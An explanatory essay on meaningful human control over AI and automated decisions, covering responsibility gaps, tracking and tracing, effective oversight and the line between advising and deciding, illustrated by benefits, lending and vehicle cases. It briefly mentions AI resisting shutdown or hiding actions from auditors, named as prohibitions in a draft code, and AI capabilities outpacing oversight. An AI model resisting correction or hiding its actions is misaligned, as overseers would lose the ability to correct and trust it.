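# Meaningful human control over AI decisions, and the difference between advising and deciding

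## What does "meaningful human control" mean, and where did the phrase come from?

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act, or help people act, in important matters. A system meets the standard when its actions respond to human reasons and people can fairly hold someone responsible for the result. The phrase entered public debate in 2013, in an argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Governments, companies and researchers now apply the phrase, or a close variant, to almost every kind of software, often while promising that AI will only advise and people will decide.

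### A refused claim

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. The agency's software reads her records, scores the risk that she is not entitled to it at 74 out of 100, and marks the claim "refuse". An official opens the claim, sees the mark and signs the refusal. When she complains, the agency replies that an official made the decision. The firm that sold the software agrees, saying that its product only advises.

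Her claim passed through six stages on its way to that letter. The *data* are the records the software reads, such as her declared income and her rent. People chose which records to include and typed them in. The *score* is the number the software computes from the data, usually based on patterns in earlier claims. Its designers choose what it predicts. A score built on past refusals estimates how earlier officials would have treated her, while one built on claims that investigators later found to be wrong comes closer to estimating whether she is entitled.

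The *threshold* is the score at which consequences begin. The agency's managers set it at 70, so her 74 counts against her. If they had set it at 75, her claim would have reached the official marked "pay", and she would probably have been paid. The *recommendation* is how the score is presented to the official. A 74 can be presented as "refuse" or as "check her income again", and the official is likely to respond differently to each. *Human review* is whatever the official then does, which may be spending an hour on the file or clicking once. The *outcome* is what happens to the claimant, including the letter, the missing payment and the right of appeal.

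Designers, clerks and managers have therefore decided much of the claim before the official sees it, and none of them had this claimant in mind. The official's role may still matter a great deal, because someone with the file, the time and the authority to disagree can notice that the income figure is a year old. But the claimant can't tell from the signature on the letter whether anyone checked.

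### In, on and out of the loop

Software of this sort, called *decision support*, gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who formally decides. Another example is a hospital program that lists likely diagnoses for a doctor.

Writers on automation commonly sort systems by the person's role once the system is running. Bonnie Docherty set out the usual scheme for weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, and it applies easily to the benefits agency. With a *human in the loop*, no refusal goes out until an official approves it. With a *human on the loop*, refusals go out automatically while a supervisor watches and can halt the run. With a *human out of the loop*, refusals go out without anyone's involvement.

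The labels don't always show how much control a person has. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, discusses the Phalanx, a gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires on a target with no human input. A person switches it on and can switch it off, so it seems to have a human on the loop. But a missile skimming the sea leaves only two or three seconds to react, so the supervisor has effectively no control over any single shot. The same problem occurs more slowly in offices. A supervisor who learns of a fault from appeals that arrive three months later can stop the next batch of refusals but can do nothing about the previous one.

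Saxton also points to an older use of "human in the loop" in machine learning, where it refers to the fairly well-defined work of labeling training data and correcting a model's mistakes. Saxton complains that when people began to apply the phrase to weapons, it still sounded reassuring but no longer had that detail. Anyone who uses it for weapons should also specify who has the authority to decide, whether there is time to intervene, whether an override exists, what the system may act against and how tightly its operators have limited it. Most of these details would also be relevant to a benefits agency.

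Two further terms describe what can go wrong even when a person approves every case. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, an official reads the claimant's latest payslip, sees that it contradicts the figure behind the score, and signs anyway because the screen shows "refuse". *Rubber-stamping* is approval without any assessment of the case, as when the official never opens the payslip. The remedies differ, because more time might stop rubber-stamping without reducing automation bias.

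### From weapons to welfare

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a report that the campaign group Article 36 published in 2013 on autonomy in British weapon systems. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In a 2018 article, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a theory, with conditions that they called tracking and tracing. Some writers credit them with the phrase itself, as Liu and Xu do in their introduction, but it was already in use by then.

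"Human control" alone is a very weak requirement, because people design and deploy every weapon. Even a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target, controls the weapon in a sense. Adding "meaningful" excludes this kind of control. According to Liu and Xu, the word stresses effectiveness, so control is meaningful only if it works and leaves a person who can be held responsible.

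Liu and Xu also cite a 2019 definition by Boardman and Butcher that is easier to apply. Under this definition, human control is meaningful when people can make informed choices, in adequate time, that influence the system towards a wanted result or away from harm. The soldier with the button has too little information to meet it, and the supervisor of the Phalanx has too little time. A doctor lacks influence if the hospital's software accepts a corrected diagnosis but then continues with its own. Liu and Xu use a similar case, and hold that a system that prevents human decisions from taking effect undermines the core of the idea.

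No definition is generally accepted, and Liu and Xu note that international humanitarian law has not adopted the phrase. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Saxton reports that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is barely more precise, because what counts as appropriate depends on the context. The vagueness of "meaningful human control" has probably helped the phrase spread, since both supporters and critics of autonomous technology can endorse it. It also means that two parties can agree to the same wording while intending different arrangements.

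The idea moved from weapons to other machines. Liu and Xu discuss cars, medical diagnosis and the courts. In a car, the relevant person may be the driver or whoever decided, years earlier, how the car should weigh its passengers against pedestrians. Liu and Xu want society to agree on that rather than leave it to programmers alone. In medicine, they want doctors to be able to change the machine's conclusion and have the change take effect. In welfare and credit, the demand more often goes by a related name, such as "meaningful human involvement", a term now in British data protection law.

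People in the weapons debate feared that machines would fire with no person present. A benefits office or bank usually does have a person present, but it is doubtful whether that makes any difference. Rules that require a person to be present do not resolve this doubt. Liu and Xu, for example, propose matching the degree of human authority to the risk. Software could handle data entry alone and make proposals in content moderation under human supervision. In high-risk work, such as robotic surgery, it would serve only as a support tool, and people would make the final decision. The agency that refused the housing claim can say that it already meets the strictest of these standards.

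### What people were asking for in 2026

By 2026 the demand for human control had broad support. According to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the conservative Steve Bannon joined progressives, labour unions and faith groups in March to back 34 principles for AI, with "keeping humans in charge" as one of five themes. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites experts who expect meaningful human control to become steadily harder to exert, and urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

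Microsoft made the phrase the foundation of its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it published on 14 September 2026 for its own MAI family of models. The code's "single overriding objective", quoted by Tilo (2026) in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, is "that humans must retain meaningful control over AI" so that it can help people to live better lives. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, by the consultant Bas Hennis (2026), describes the clauses behind that objective. Under these clauses, models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and they must not hide their actions from human auditors. A model working on its own has an agreed stopping point and needs fresh authorisation to go further. If it can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code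 of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft also obliges models to communicate in ways that humans can understand.

These promises are about future models. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not using the draft in training when it opened the consultation, and that it planned a revised version to guide development in 2027 and beyond. The code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, Hennis adds, and it does not change existing legal duties.

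Control in this document mostly means that people can stop and correct the model. The document also ranks the code first, then the policies of the "operator" that builds a product on the model, then the preferences of the user. If the benefits agency built its scoring tool on such a model, the agency would be the operator, the official would be the user, and the claimant would have no place in the ranking. Even if the model followed every clause that Hennis and Reuters describe and produced a clear, polite recommendation to refuse the claim, the official could still sign four hundred such recommendations a day without reading them.

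Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked for something larger on 30 November 2026, in evidence to the Liaison Committee of the House of Commons. The core principle, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
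- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will pursue these in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies, in the hope of agreeing a "Manchester Compact".

Burnham left out the word "meaningful", though the guardrail about noticing trouble and stepping in supplies some of its content. The Burnham speech also addressed a very different worry from decisions in a benefits office. In the transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham reads from a letter by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability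 to oversee and control them. It was referring to AI companies that use AI to build their next models, perhaps one day without human involvement. Control here means control over a technology and the firms that develop it. Even if a government obtained all four guardrails, its agencies could still send out refusals that nobody had thought about.

### Authority, influence and answerability

When the agency says that "an official decided", it gives one answer to three separate questions.

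One question is who has *authority*, meaning the power under the law or the organisation's rules to settle the outcome. Here the official has it, and the claimant could confirm this from the agency's rules on who may sign. "Human in the loop" normally describes who has authority.

Another question concerns *influence*, or how much the recommendation affects the outcome. Written rules don't show this, so one would have to give officials the same file twice, marked "refuse" once and "pay" once, and see whether their decision changed. If they refuse 90 per cent of claims marked "refuse" and 20 per cent of the same claims marked "pay", the recommendation shifts the chance of refusal by 70 percentage points, regardless of who signs the decision. Large influence isn't necessarily a fault. Doctors follow a reliable blood test nearly every time, and patients benefit, provided that the doctor would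 notice a result that made no sense.

The last concerns *answerability*, meaning who must explain the refusal and whom the claimant can fairly blame if it was wrong. The official who signed it could not see how the score was produced, the managers who chose the threshold never saw the claim, and the firm only advised. If all these excuses hold, there is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which it seems no person can fairly be blamed, because no one controlled or could foresee what the machine did. But the excuses may not hold, since managers who set a threshold can foresee that some people will fall on the wrong side of it by mistake.

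Authority, influence and accountability can lie with different people. An official who rubber-stamps a score has the authority to decide the claim but hardly any influence on the outcome. The score's designers influence thousands of claims without having the authority to decide any of them. A minister answers to parliament for refusals that no minister reads, and most people accept this because answering for an office is different from being to blame for a particular error.

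Microsoft's clauses on override and shutdown protect authority over the model. Burnham's guardrails on openness and independent checks would make developers more answerable, and the guardrail on stepping in also concerns authority. Neither statement requires anyone to find out how far a recommendation influences the person who receives it. The claim that software only advises is a claim about influence, but the agency's evidence for it was a signature, which establishes authority.

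## What has to be true for a person to be in control of what a machine does?

When the agency refused the housing claim, the official, the managers and the software firm each had an excuse, though some looked weak. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave everyone with a good excuse. The main philosophical theory of meaningful human control grew out of that worry, so it defines control as whatever would make it fair to hold someone responsible for what the machine did.

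### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the ordinary idea that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives to choose from. For most machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the result, and accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burning normally sets fire to a house, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

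Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground as it drives, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command. The programmer wrote a suitable program without mistakes, and the vehicle's choice depended on records it made after landing. In another example, an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting that costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but could not have predicted this wait. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a better engineer could not have removed them all.

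Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give such machines up. Matthias also dismissed, in a footnote, the obvious remedy of having a human expert check every output. The footnote's example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. A place that had a pathologist to check the output would not need the program. With decision support, an expert does check the output, so it is much more important to know whether checking gives the expert control.

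In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion, that armies should not use autonomous weapons. As Veluwenkamp (2022) recounts in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He considered whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime, but none seemed suitable.

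Other philosophers, such as Daniel Tigard, deny that machines create responsibility gaps at all. Some try to fill the gaps. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, for example, hold the drivers of self-driving cars responsible as a group, which might justify a compulsory tax or insurance. Still others doubt that a gap is bad in itself, and an example from Matthias supports them. If a technician loses a Mars vehicle while steering it by radio through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the cost. That seems reasonable for a lost vehicle, but less satisfactory for a woman whose next claim will go to the same software. A fund could repay her rent, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to find the fault in the software.

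Matthias's argument also has a weak point. Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible for a particular error because nobody could have predicted it, and sets statistical knowledge aside because it can't rule out any single error. As with the agency's threshold, though, managers who know the error rate can foresee that some people will suffer, and those people can fairly ask what the managers did to catch the mistakes. Responsibility gaps are therefore probably rarer than Matthias suggests, at least where someone has measured how often the machine errs.

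Veluwenkamp argues that control would matter even if there were no responsibility gaps, because the right person ought to have it. A separate, practical worry is that someone may be responsible for a harm, but so many people contributed to the system that nobody can work out who.

### Guidance control

Most writers now build on a theory of human responsibility from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They tried to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if upbringing, biology and circumstance cause everything they do. They argued that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which has two parts.

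One part concerns the process that produces a person's action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism. It must respond to reasons, meaning that in a fairly wide range of circumstances, a person acting on it would notice a strong reason to do something else and then do it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help may fully agree that they ought to go out and still be unable to, so their mechanism doesn't respond to reasons in the way required. The test is about how the mechanism is disposed to work, so it doesn't matter whether the person could have brought about different circumstances.

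The other part is ownership, which means that the person has taken responsibility for the mechanism. To do so, they must see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for this. Victims of brainwashing don't meet this condition because, although their behaviour may respond very well to reasons, the reasons are someone else's. People who toss a coin to settle an important matter do meet it, because they knowingly chose to rely on the coin and can't blame it afterwards. An official who resolves to sign whatever the screen shows is in much the same position, as long as they know how reliable it is.

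### From a mind to a machine

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned this into a theory of machines in three steps.

When people act through a machine, the mechanism that produces the action extends beyond any one person's mind. It includes the machine, its operators, the screens between them and the rules they work under. In the theory, "system" means all of these together.

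Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven next restate responsiveness to reasons as *tracking*, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer win match point at Wimbledon and switches off, unaware that it has started raining and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer then wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief that he won this year is true, but they would have believed it even if he had lost, so they don't know it. Machines can be right by accident in the same way. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. When someone asked what it was using, it turned out to be detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow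 a wolf.

Control needs tracking of two kinds. The system must register the facts that matter morally, such as whether there are children near a target. Its behaviour must also change when the relevant human reasons change. In the housing case, two conditional statements would have to be true:

- If the claimant were entitled to the benefit, the agency would pay her.
- If she were not entitled, the agency would refuse.

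Both conditions have to hold across a good range of cases, including unusual ones. An agency that relies on year-old income figures may get most claims right, but it fails the first condition for anyone who has recently lost a job. Since the system includes the official, an official who reliably caught these errors would provide the tracking that the software lacks.

The last step turns ownership into *tracing*. A drunk driver who hits someone may be unable to control the car at that moment, but we still hold them responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Fischer and Ravizza trace responsibility through one person's history, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace it through a chain of people. A pilot ought to check before take-off that the cockpit will allow them to do their duty, but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of this. If the pilot could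 not have discovered a fault, one of these people may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to meet two conditions. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its effects may be, and also that others may rightly hold them to account for it. If programmers know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, no one meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap. They add that people who know a machine's limits and expect to answer for it have both the ability and a motive to prevent harm, so tracing isn't mainly a way of finding someone to blame.

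### A driver with a foot near the brake

In 2016 a man died when his Tesla Model S, steering itself in "Autopilot" mode, drove into a lorry that was crossing the road. The car's sensors had failed to recognise the lorry. Autopilot only partly automated the driving, so the driver had to stay alert and ready to take over at any moment. Tesla argued that the car had worked within its known limits and that the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

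This driver had control in the sense that he could affect the machine, since the car would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) explain in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* why that was not enough for meaningful human control.

The tracing condition may not have been met. The manufacturer knew what the car could not do, but argued in its defence that the driver was responsible. The driver may have known that he was responsible, but he may have had little idea how limited the car's vision was, or how hard it is to keep watching a car that nearly always drives well. The name "Autopilot" probably added to the misunderstanding. If so, knowledge and responsibility were split between the manufacturer and the driver, as they were between the programmers and the commanders, and it would be unfair to hold the driver fully responsible.

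The car tracked the driver's immediate intentions perfectly. It turned when he turned the wheel and drove itself when he let go. But it could not track his intention to arrive alive. It did not detect the lorry, or that the driver was in no position to step in, although he had not touched the controls for a long time. A better car might have slowed down after he ignored the warnings and stopped in the emergency lane. That car would have been more automated than the real one but, on this theory, under more human control, because it would have done more of what the driver and everyone else on the road wanted.

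An engineer who had designed that emergency stop would have improved control over the car years earlier, without ever meeting the driver. Road planners can also improve control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that can't cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. Tracing still applies to the engineer's work, even at that distance from the driver, so somebody has to understand how the car will behave with real, bored drivers and accept responsibility for it.

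Putting a person in the car does not satisfy that requirement. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 with a safety driver on board. Commentators have suggested that responsibility could lie with the driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators who allowed the test. Naming the safety driver because they were nearest would not establish tracing. The driver would also have needed suitable training and a car that made it feasible to act in time.

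*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model that scores how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert over it. Such a score could help compare two designs, but it would not show whose wishes the car ought to follow.

### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons count. They require only that the reasons come from humans, who may be drivers, designers, lawmakers or others. According to Liu and Xu, the philosopher Scott Robbins has examined the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word to show how many things it can mean. Much of the later dispute is about the word "human".

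Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how closely they bear on what the machine does. The intention to brake is very close to the action, the plan to get home is further away, and traffic law and a society's values are further still. For example, a designer might use this scale to give a car two rules. The car acts on a near reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that pass, it acts on the nearest.

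Two stories illustrate the rules. Lucy distrusts her car's autopilot and drives home through thick fog herself. The car lets her drive, but takes over to swerve round a wreck she hasn't seen, because she also wants to get home safely. John comes to the same wreck with his autopilot on. He is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disconnects the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help, as the law requires.

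Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't recommend John's car, and they note that other rules could give more weight to personal freedom. Still, it is awkward for the theory that the car counts as being under meaningful human control when the only person in it has no control. A company or government that promises "human control" therefore promises little unless it says which people will have that control.

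Veluwenkamp objects that this approach has machines track the wrong kind of reasons. Intentions and plans are *motivating* reasons, the considerations that move someone to act. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that Fischer and Ravizza's theory has to be about normative reasons, because a drug addict acts on motivating reasons but still lacks control, since they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If the theory of machines is justified by the theory of persons, then machines should track normative reasons too.

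Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They hold that the attack is under meaningful human control, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. But on Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon would seem to fail tracking because it doesn't respond to the strongest reasons there are, although the attack can still be traced to the commander.

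The objection also affects how several supporters of the theory assign responsibility. They use tracking to find out who is responsible, assuming that the person in control is whoever's reasons the machine follows. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that good reasons are the same for everyone. If a fact is a reason for the designer, it is equally a reason for the operator, so the reasons a machine follows can't show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters could deny that reasons are shared in this way, which would rule out some popular moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons and lose the link with Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which Veluwenkamp finds most plausible. That does seem the best of the three, because knowing that software responds correctly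 to entitlement doesn't help a claimant find out who must answer for it when it fails.

### When reasons don't settle the matter

Both sides of that dispute assume that the right reasons are enough to determine what a system should do. Kozlovski denies this. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he considers someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. There may be good reasons for each, and neither career may be better, yet they aren't equally good in the way two identical coins are. More information or computing power would not help. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common and include serious ones, like which of two patients should receive an organ.

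He uses this against both proposals. Normative reasons often fail to settle a choice. They can also be the wrong guide, as when a gambling addict carrying their child's college fund tells a car to drive to a casino. The normative reasons are against the trip, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. (Veluwenkamp might reply that people's freedom to run their own lives is itself a normative reason.) One could instead limit in advance which reasons the car may consider, so that it never assesses a passenger's destination, but the remaining reasons may still conflict without settling the choice.

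Kozlovski objects that the scale of near and distant reasons would need a common unit for weighing reasons, which often doesn't exist. For instance, no formula could determine how severely an officer should punish a mutiny over unpaid wages. The objection is only partly fair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by their distance from the action, and their example rules need only that ranking. But the rules don't help when two reasons are equally distant, as the two patients' claims presumably are.

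Unsettled choices also make tracing harder. Suppose that a program recommends giving the organ to patient A, and the doctor has to justify this to patient B. A's age alone wouldn't justify the choice, since there was as much to say for B, so the doctor would need to know how the designers made the program weigh one consideration against another. Even in clear cases, reviewers often lack this kind of knowledge. Kozlovski borrows the example of Herbert, a personnel executive who rejects a candidate called April on the recommendation of accredited software. The software is biased against black women, and Herbert has no way of knowing. Although he made the final decision, he isn't responsible for the discrimination in any of three senses: it would be unfair to blame him for it, he can't explain why April scored badly, and the rejection doesn't express his values.

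Some theorists think software should make no recommendation when reasons don't settle the choice, though Kozlovski warns that this could make the software far less useful. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that people facing such a choice can commit themselves to one option and thereby give themselves a reason for it. If Chang is right, a person's decision contributes most in these cases. A ranked list is also misleading here, because putting A above B hides that there was a choice to make.

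### Effective oversight by one person

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system of people and machines, but employers usually have to appoint a particular person to watch over it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what that person needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. An overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

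- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives none.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can boredom.
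- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

The first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They credit Fischer and Ravizza, whose concept of guidance control they use to define self-control. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree required depends on the work.

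The list helps diagnose problems because ordinary office arrangements affect different conditions. An overseer with only a few seconds per case may have no time to understand a warning. A hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and prevent unfairness has two aims that can conflict. Requiring overseers to file a report whenever they override the system could make them more careful, but it could also discourage them from overriding it at all.

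There is some evidence that people notice when the conditions for control are missing. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. Such feelings can be wrong, however. An overseer whose stop button is broken may feel fully in control until they press it. Employers also can't guarantee that overseers have good intentions, although *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

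The two accounts often agree, and neither would accept the 2016 driver as an adequate safeguard, for example. But they differ over bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer is responsible for the results but is ineffective because of the fourth condition. As with the unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that the admissions are under meaningful human control, so long as the overseer's reasons are the ones that count. They openly accept that a system can be under control and serve bad ends. Anyone who wants "human control" to protect applicants therefore needs something like the fourth condition, or Veluwenkamp's good reasons.

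They also differ when the overseer is useless but the system is good. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving cars, a job too dull for any normal person to stay focused on. This oversight is ineffective, but the fleet might still satisfy tracking and tracing if the cars respond well to the needs of everyone on the road and someone at the company understands the cars' limits and accepts responsibility for them.

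The housing agency could end up in the same position. Suppose it improves its software until the right people nearly always get paid, and puts a named manager in charge who knows the error rate and answers for it. Its officials still sign four hundred recommendations a day without reading them. The agency's decisions might then be under meaningful human control, even though the officials' oversight would fail because they lack knowledge and probably attention. To defend a refusal, the agency would have to point to the manager and the software's record, since the official's signature would add nothing to the defense.

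## What separates giving advice from deciding the outcome?

An official who signs four hundred refusals a day makes the final decision on each one. It would still be odd to call the software that produces the refusals an adviser, although the firm that sold it does. Whether the firm is right depends on what advice is, which legal philosophers have tried to work out by contrasting advice with authority.

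### Advice, orders and expert opinion

Ordinary advice is one more reason to weigh with the rest. If a friend warns that a flat is damp, the buyer sets this against the low price and the short walk to work. An order from someone with authority instead replaces some of the listener's own reasons. When a manager tells an employee to count the stock today, the employee shouldn't weigh the order against their own view that Thursday would be more efficient. Joseph Raz called reasons of this kind *pre-emptive*. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz's formula that such a reason is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons" but takes the place of some of them. Authority has limits, however. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a manager's order displaces thoughts about efficiency, but perhaps not the thought that the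 work is dangerous or immoral.

Raz held that people normally have reason to accept an authority if they would do better by following it than by working things out for themselves. This seems to give authority to anyone, or anything, with a good enough record. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, discusses Stephen Darwall's objection that a financial expert can advise a client but has no right to be obeyed, even though the client may be wise to follow the expert's instructions. Accurate software seems to be in the same position. If a loan officer has to follow it, that is because the bank has used its own authority to order her to.

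The contrast between weighing advice and obeying orders is less clear with experts. Raz thought that expert advice should also pre-empt a person's own assessment of the evidence, because otherwise they don't benefit from the advice. Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* lists deference to experts, along with promises and vows, among the many things Raz hoped to explain this way. Everyday life supports Raz, since a patient with a rash doesn't average the dermatologist's diagnosis with their own guess. But the diagnosis replaces only the patient's view of the facts, and the patient still decides whether to put up with a cream's side effects. The Encyclopedia calls the doctor a theoretical authority, who gives reasons for belief, and the manager a practical one, who gives reasons for action.

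Software can easily cross from advising to deciding. A program that estimates a borrower's chance of default at one in five provides an expert opinion. If it also displays "decline", its output includes a judgment about what the bank should do.

### One officer, five arrangements

There are at least five things one could look at to tell whether a person decided or merely passed on a machine's decision:

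- *Last word*: whether the person's answer is the one that takes effect.
- *Freedom to depart*: whether they can reject the recommendation without a penalty or much extra work.
- *Own information*: whether they know, or can find out, things about the case that the software didn't use.
- *Own reasons*: whether they could justify the outcome without mentioning the recommendation, and really acted on that justification.
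- *Difference made*: whether a different recommendation would have led to a different outcome. If so, the software had some share in the decision.

Suppose a bank's software estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and recommends "lend" or "decline". The same conscientious loan officer uses it in five arrangements. The table shows what we would expect of such an officer, though a real one might act differently.

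| Arrangement | Last word | Freedom to depart | Own information | Own reasons | Would a different recommendation change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She records her own view, then sees the score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only where she changes her mind |
| She sees the score, then reads the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard to tell | Probably more often |
| The recommendation stands unless she writes a report against it | Yes | At a cost | Yes | Sometimes | Often |
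| Software declines 495 of 500 applicants and she reviews the other 5 | For the 5 | For the 5 | For the 5 | For the 5 | It would give any of the 495 a chance |
| She has a few seconds per file | Yes | In theory | No time to use it | Hardly | Nearly always |

A reviewer can have the final say on every file she sees under very different arrangements, so that alone shows very little about how much control she has over the outcome.

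The top two rows differ only in the order of events. An officer who records her view before seeing the score leaves evidence of what she would have done alone. If she disagrees with the software on 20 files out of 100 and gives way on 8, the bank knows that the score changed 8 outcomes. If she sees the score first, nobody can know how many outcomes it changed, perhaps not even her, because she may sincerely give reasons that she wouldn't have thought of otherwise. But recording her view first doesn't guarantee that it will affect the outcome. If she gives way on all 20, the bank ends up with exactly the software's list, even though she was free to depart from it, had her own information and formed her own view.

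She may know that an applicant has just started a better job, but if disagreeing with the software requires a 40-minute report to her manager, she will probably do it only when she is sure. The software's recommendation then stands in every doubtful case. Tony Bader warns in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that oversight becomes ceremonial when managers must defend every departure from a recommendation. A bank could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons when she agrees.

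Advice can change an outcome without deciding it. A colleague who points out that a payslip is forged may completely change the outcome, but has only advised, because the officer can check the payslip herself. If an officer refuses everyone from a certain district, the software makes no difference to those applicants. A person has certainly decided their cases, but they don't benefit from that.

### Decisions made in stages

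When software screens 500 loan applicants down to five, the officer gives those five her full attention and never hears of the other 495. If she lends to two of the five, a person has approved every loan the bank made, but software decided 495 of the 498 refusals. Any officer would have refused some of those 495 applicants, but nobody will find out which ones.

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine how such chains of steps affect Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. They find five complications. First, a process may have plenty of human input overall but none in some people's cases. Second, it is unclear whether the decision lies in the score, the cut-off, the shortlist or the signature. Third, it is unclear whether an effect has to happen to count as significant,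 or whether it is enough that it could have happened. Fourth, automation early in the chain can rule out outcomes before a person is involved. For example, if the bank's software has already set the interest rate at 19 per cent, the officer can offer a loan but not an affordable one. Fifth, attention to the last step distracts from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, thinks this may be the most significant problem, because the earlier steps shape the choices left to the person at the end.

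Binns and Veale doubt that courts can find a clear, fair and consistent interpretation for many realistic cases. However, the EU's highest court has since treated a credit score as a decision in its SCHUFA ruling.

Software can affect outcomes even when it removes no applicants from consideration. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the British Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials gave more scrutiny to applicants rated riskier. When campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The department dropped the tool before a court could hear the case.

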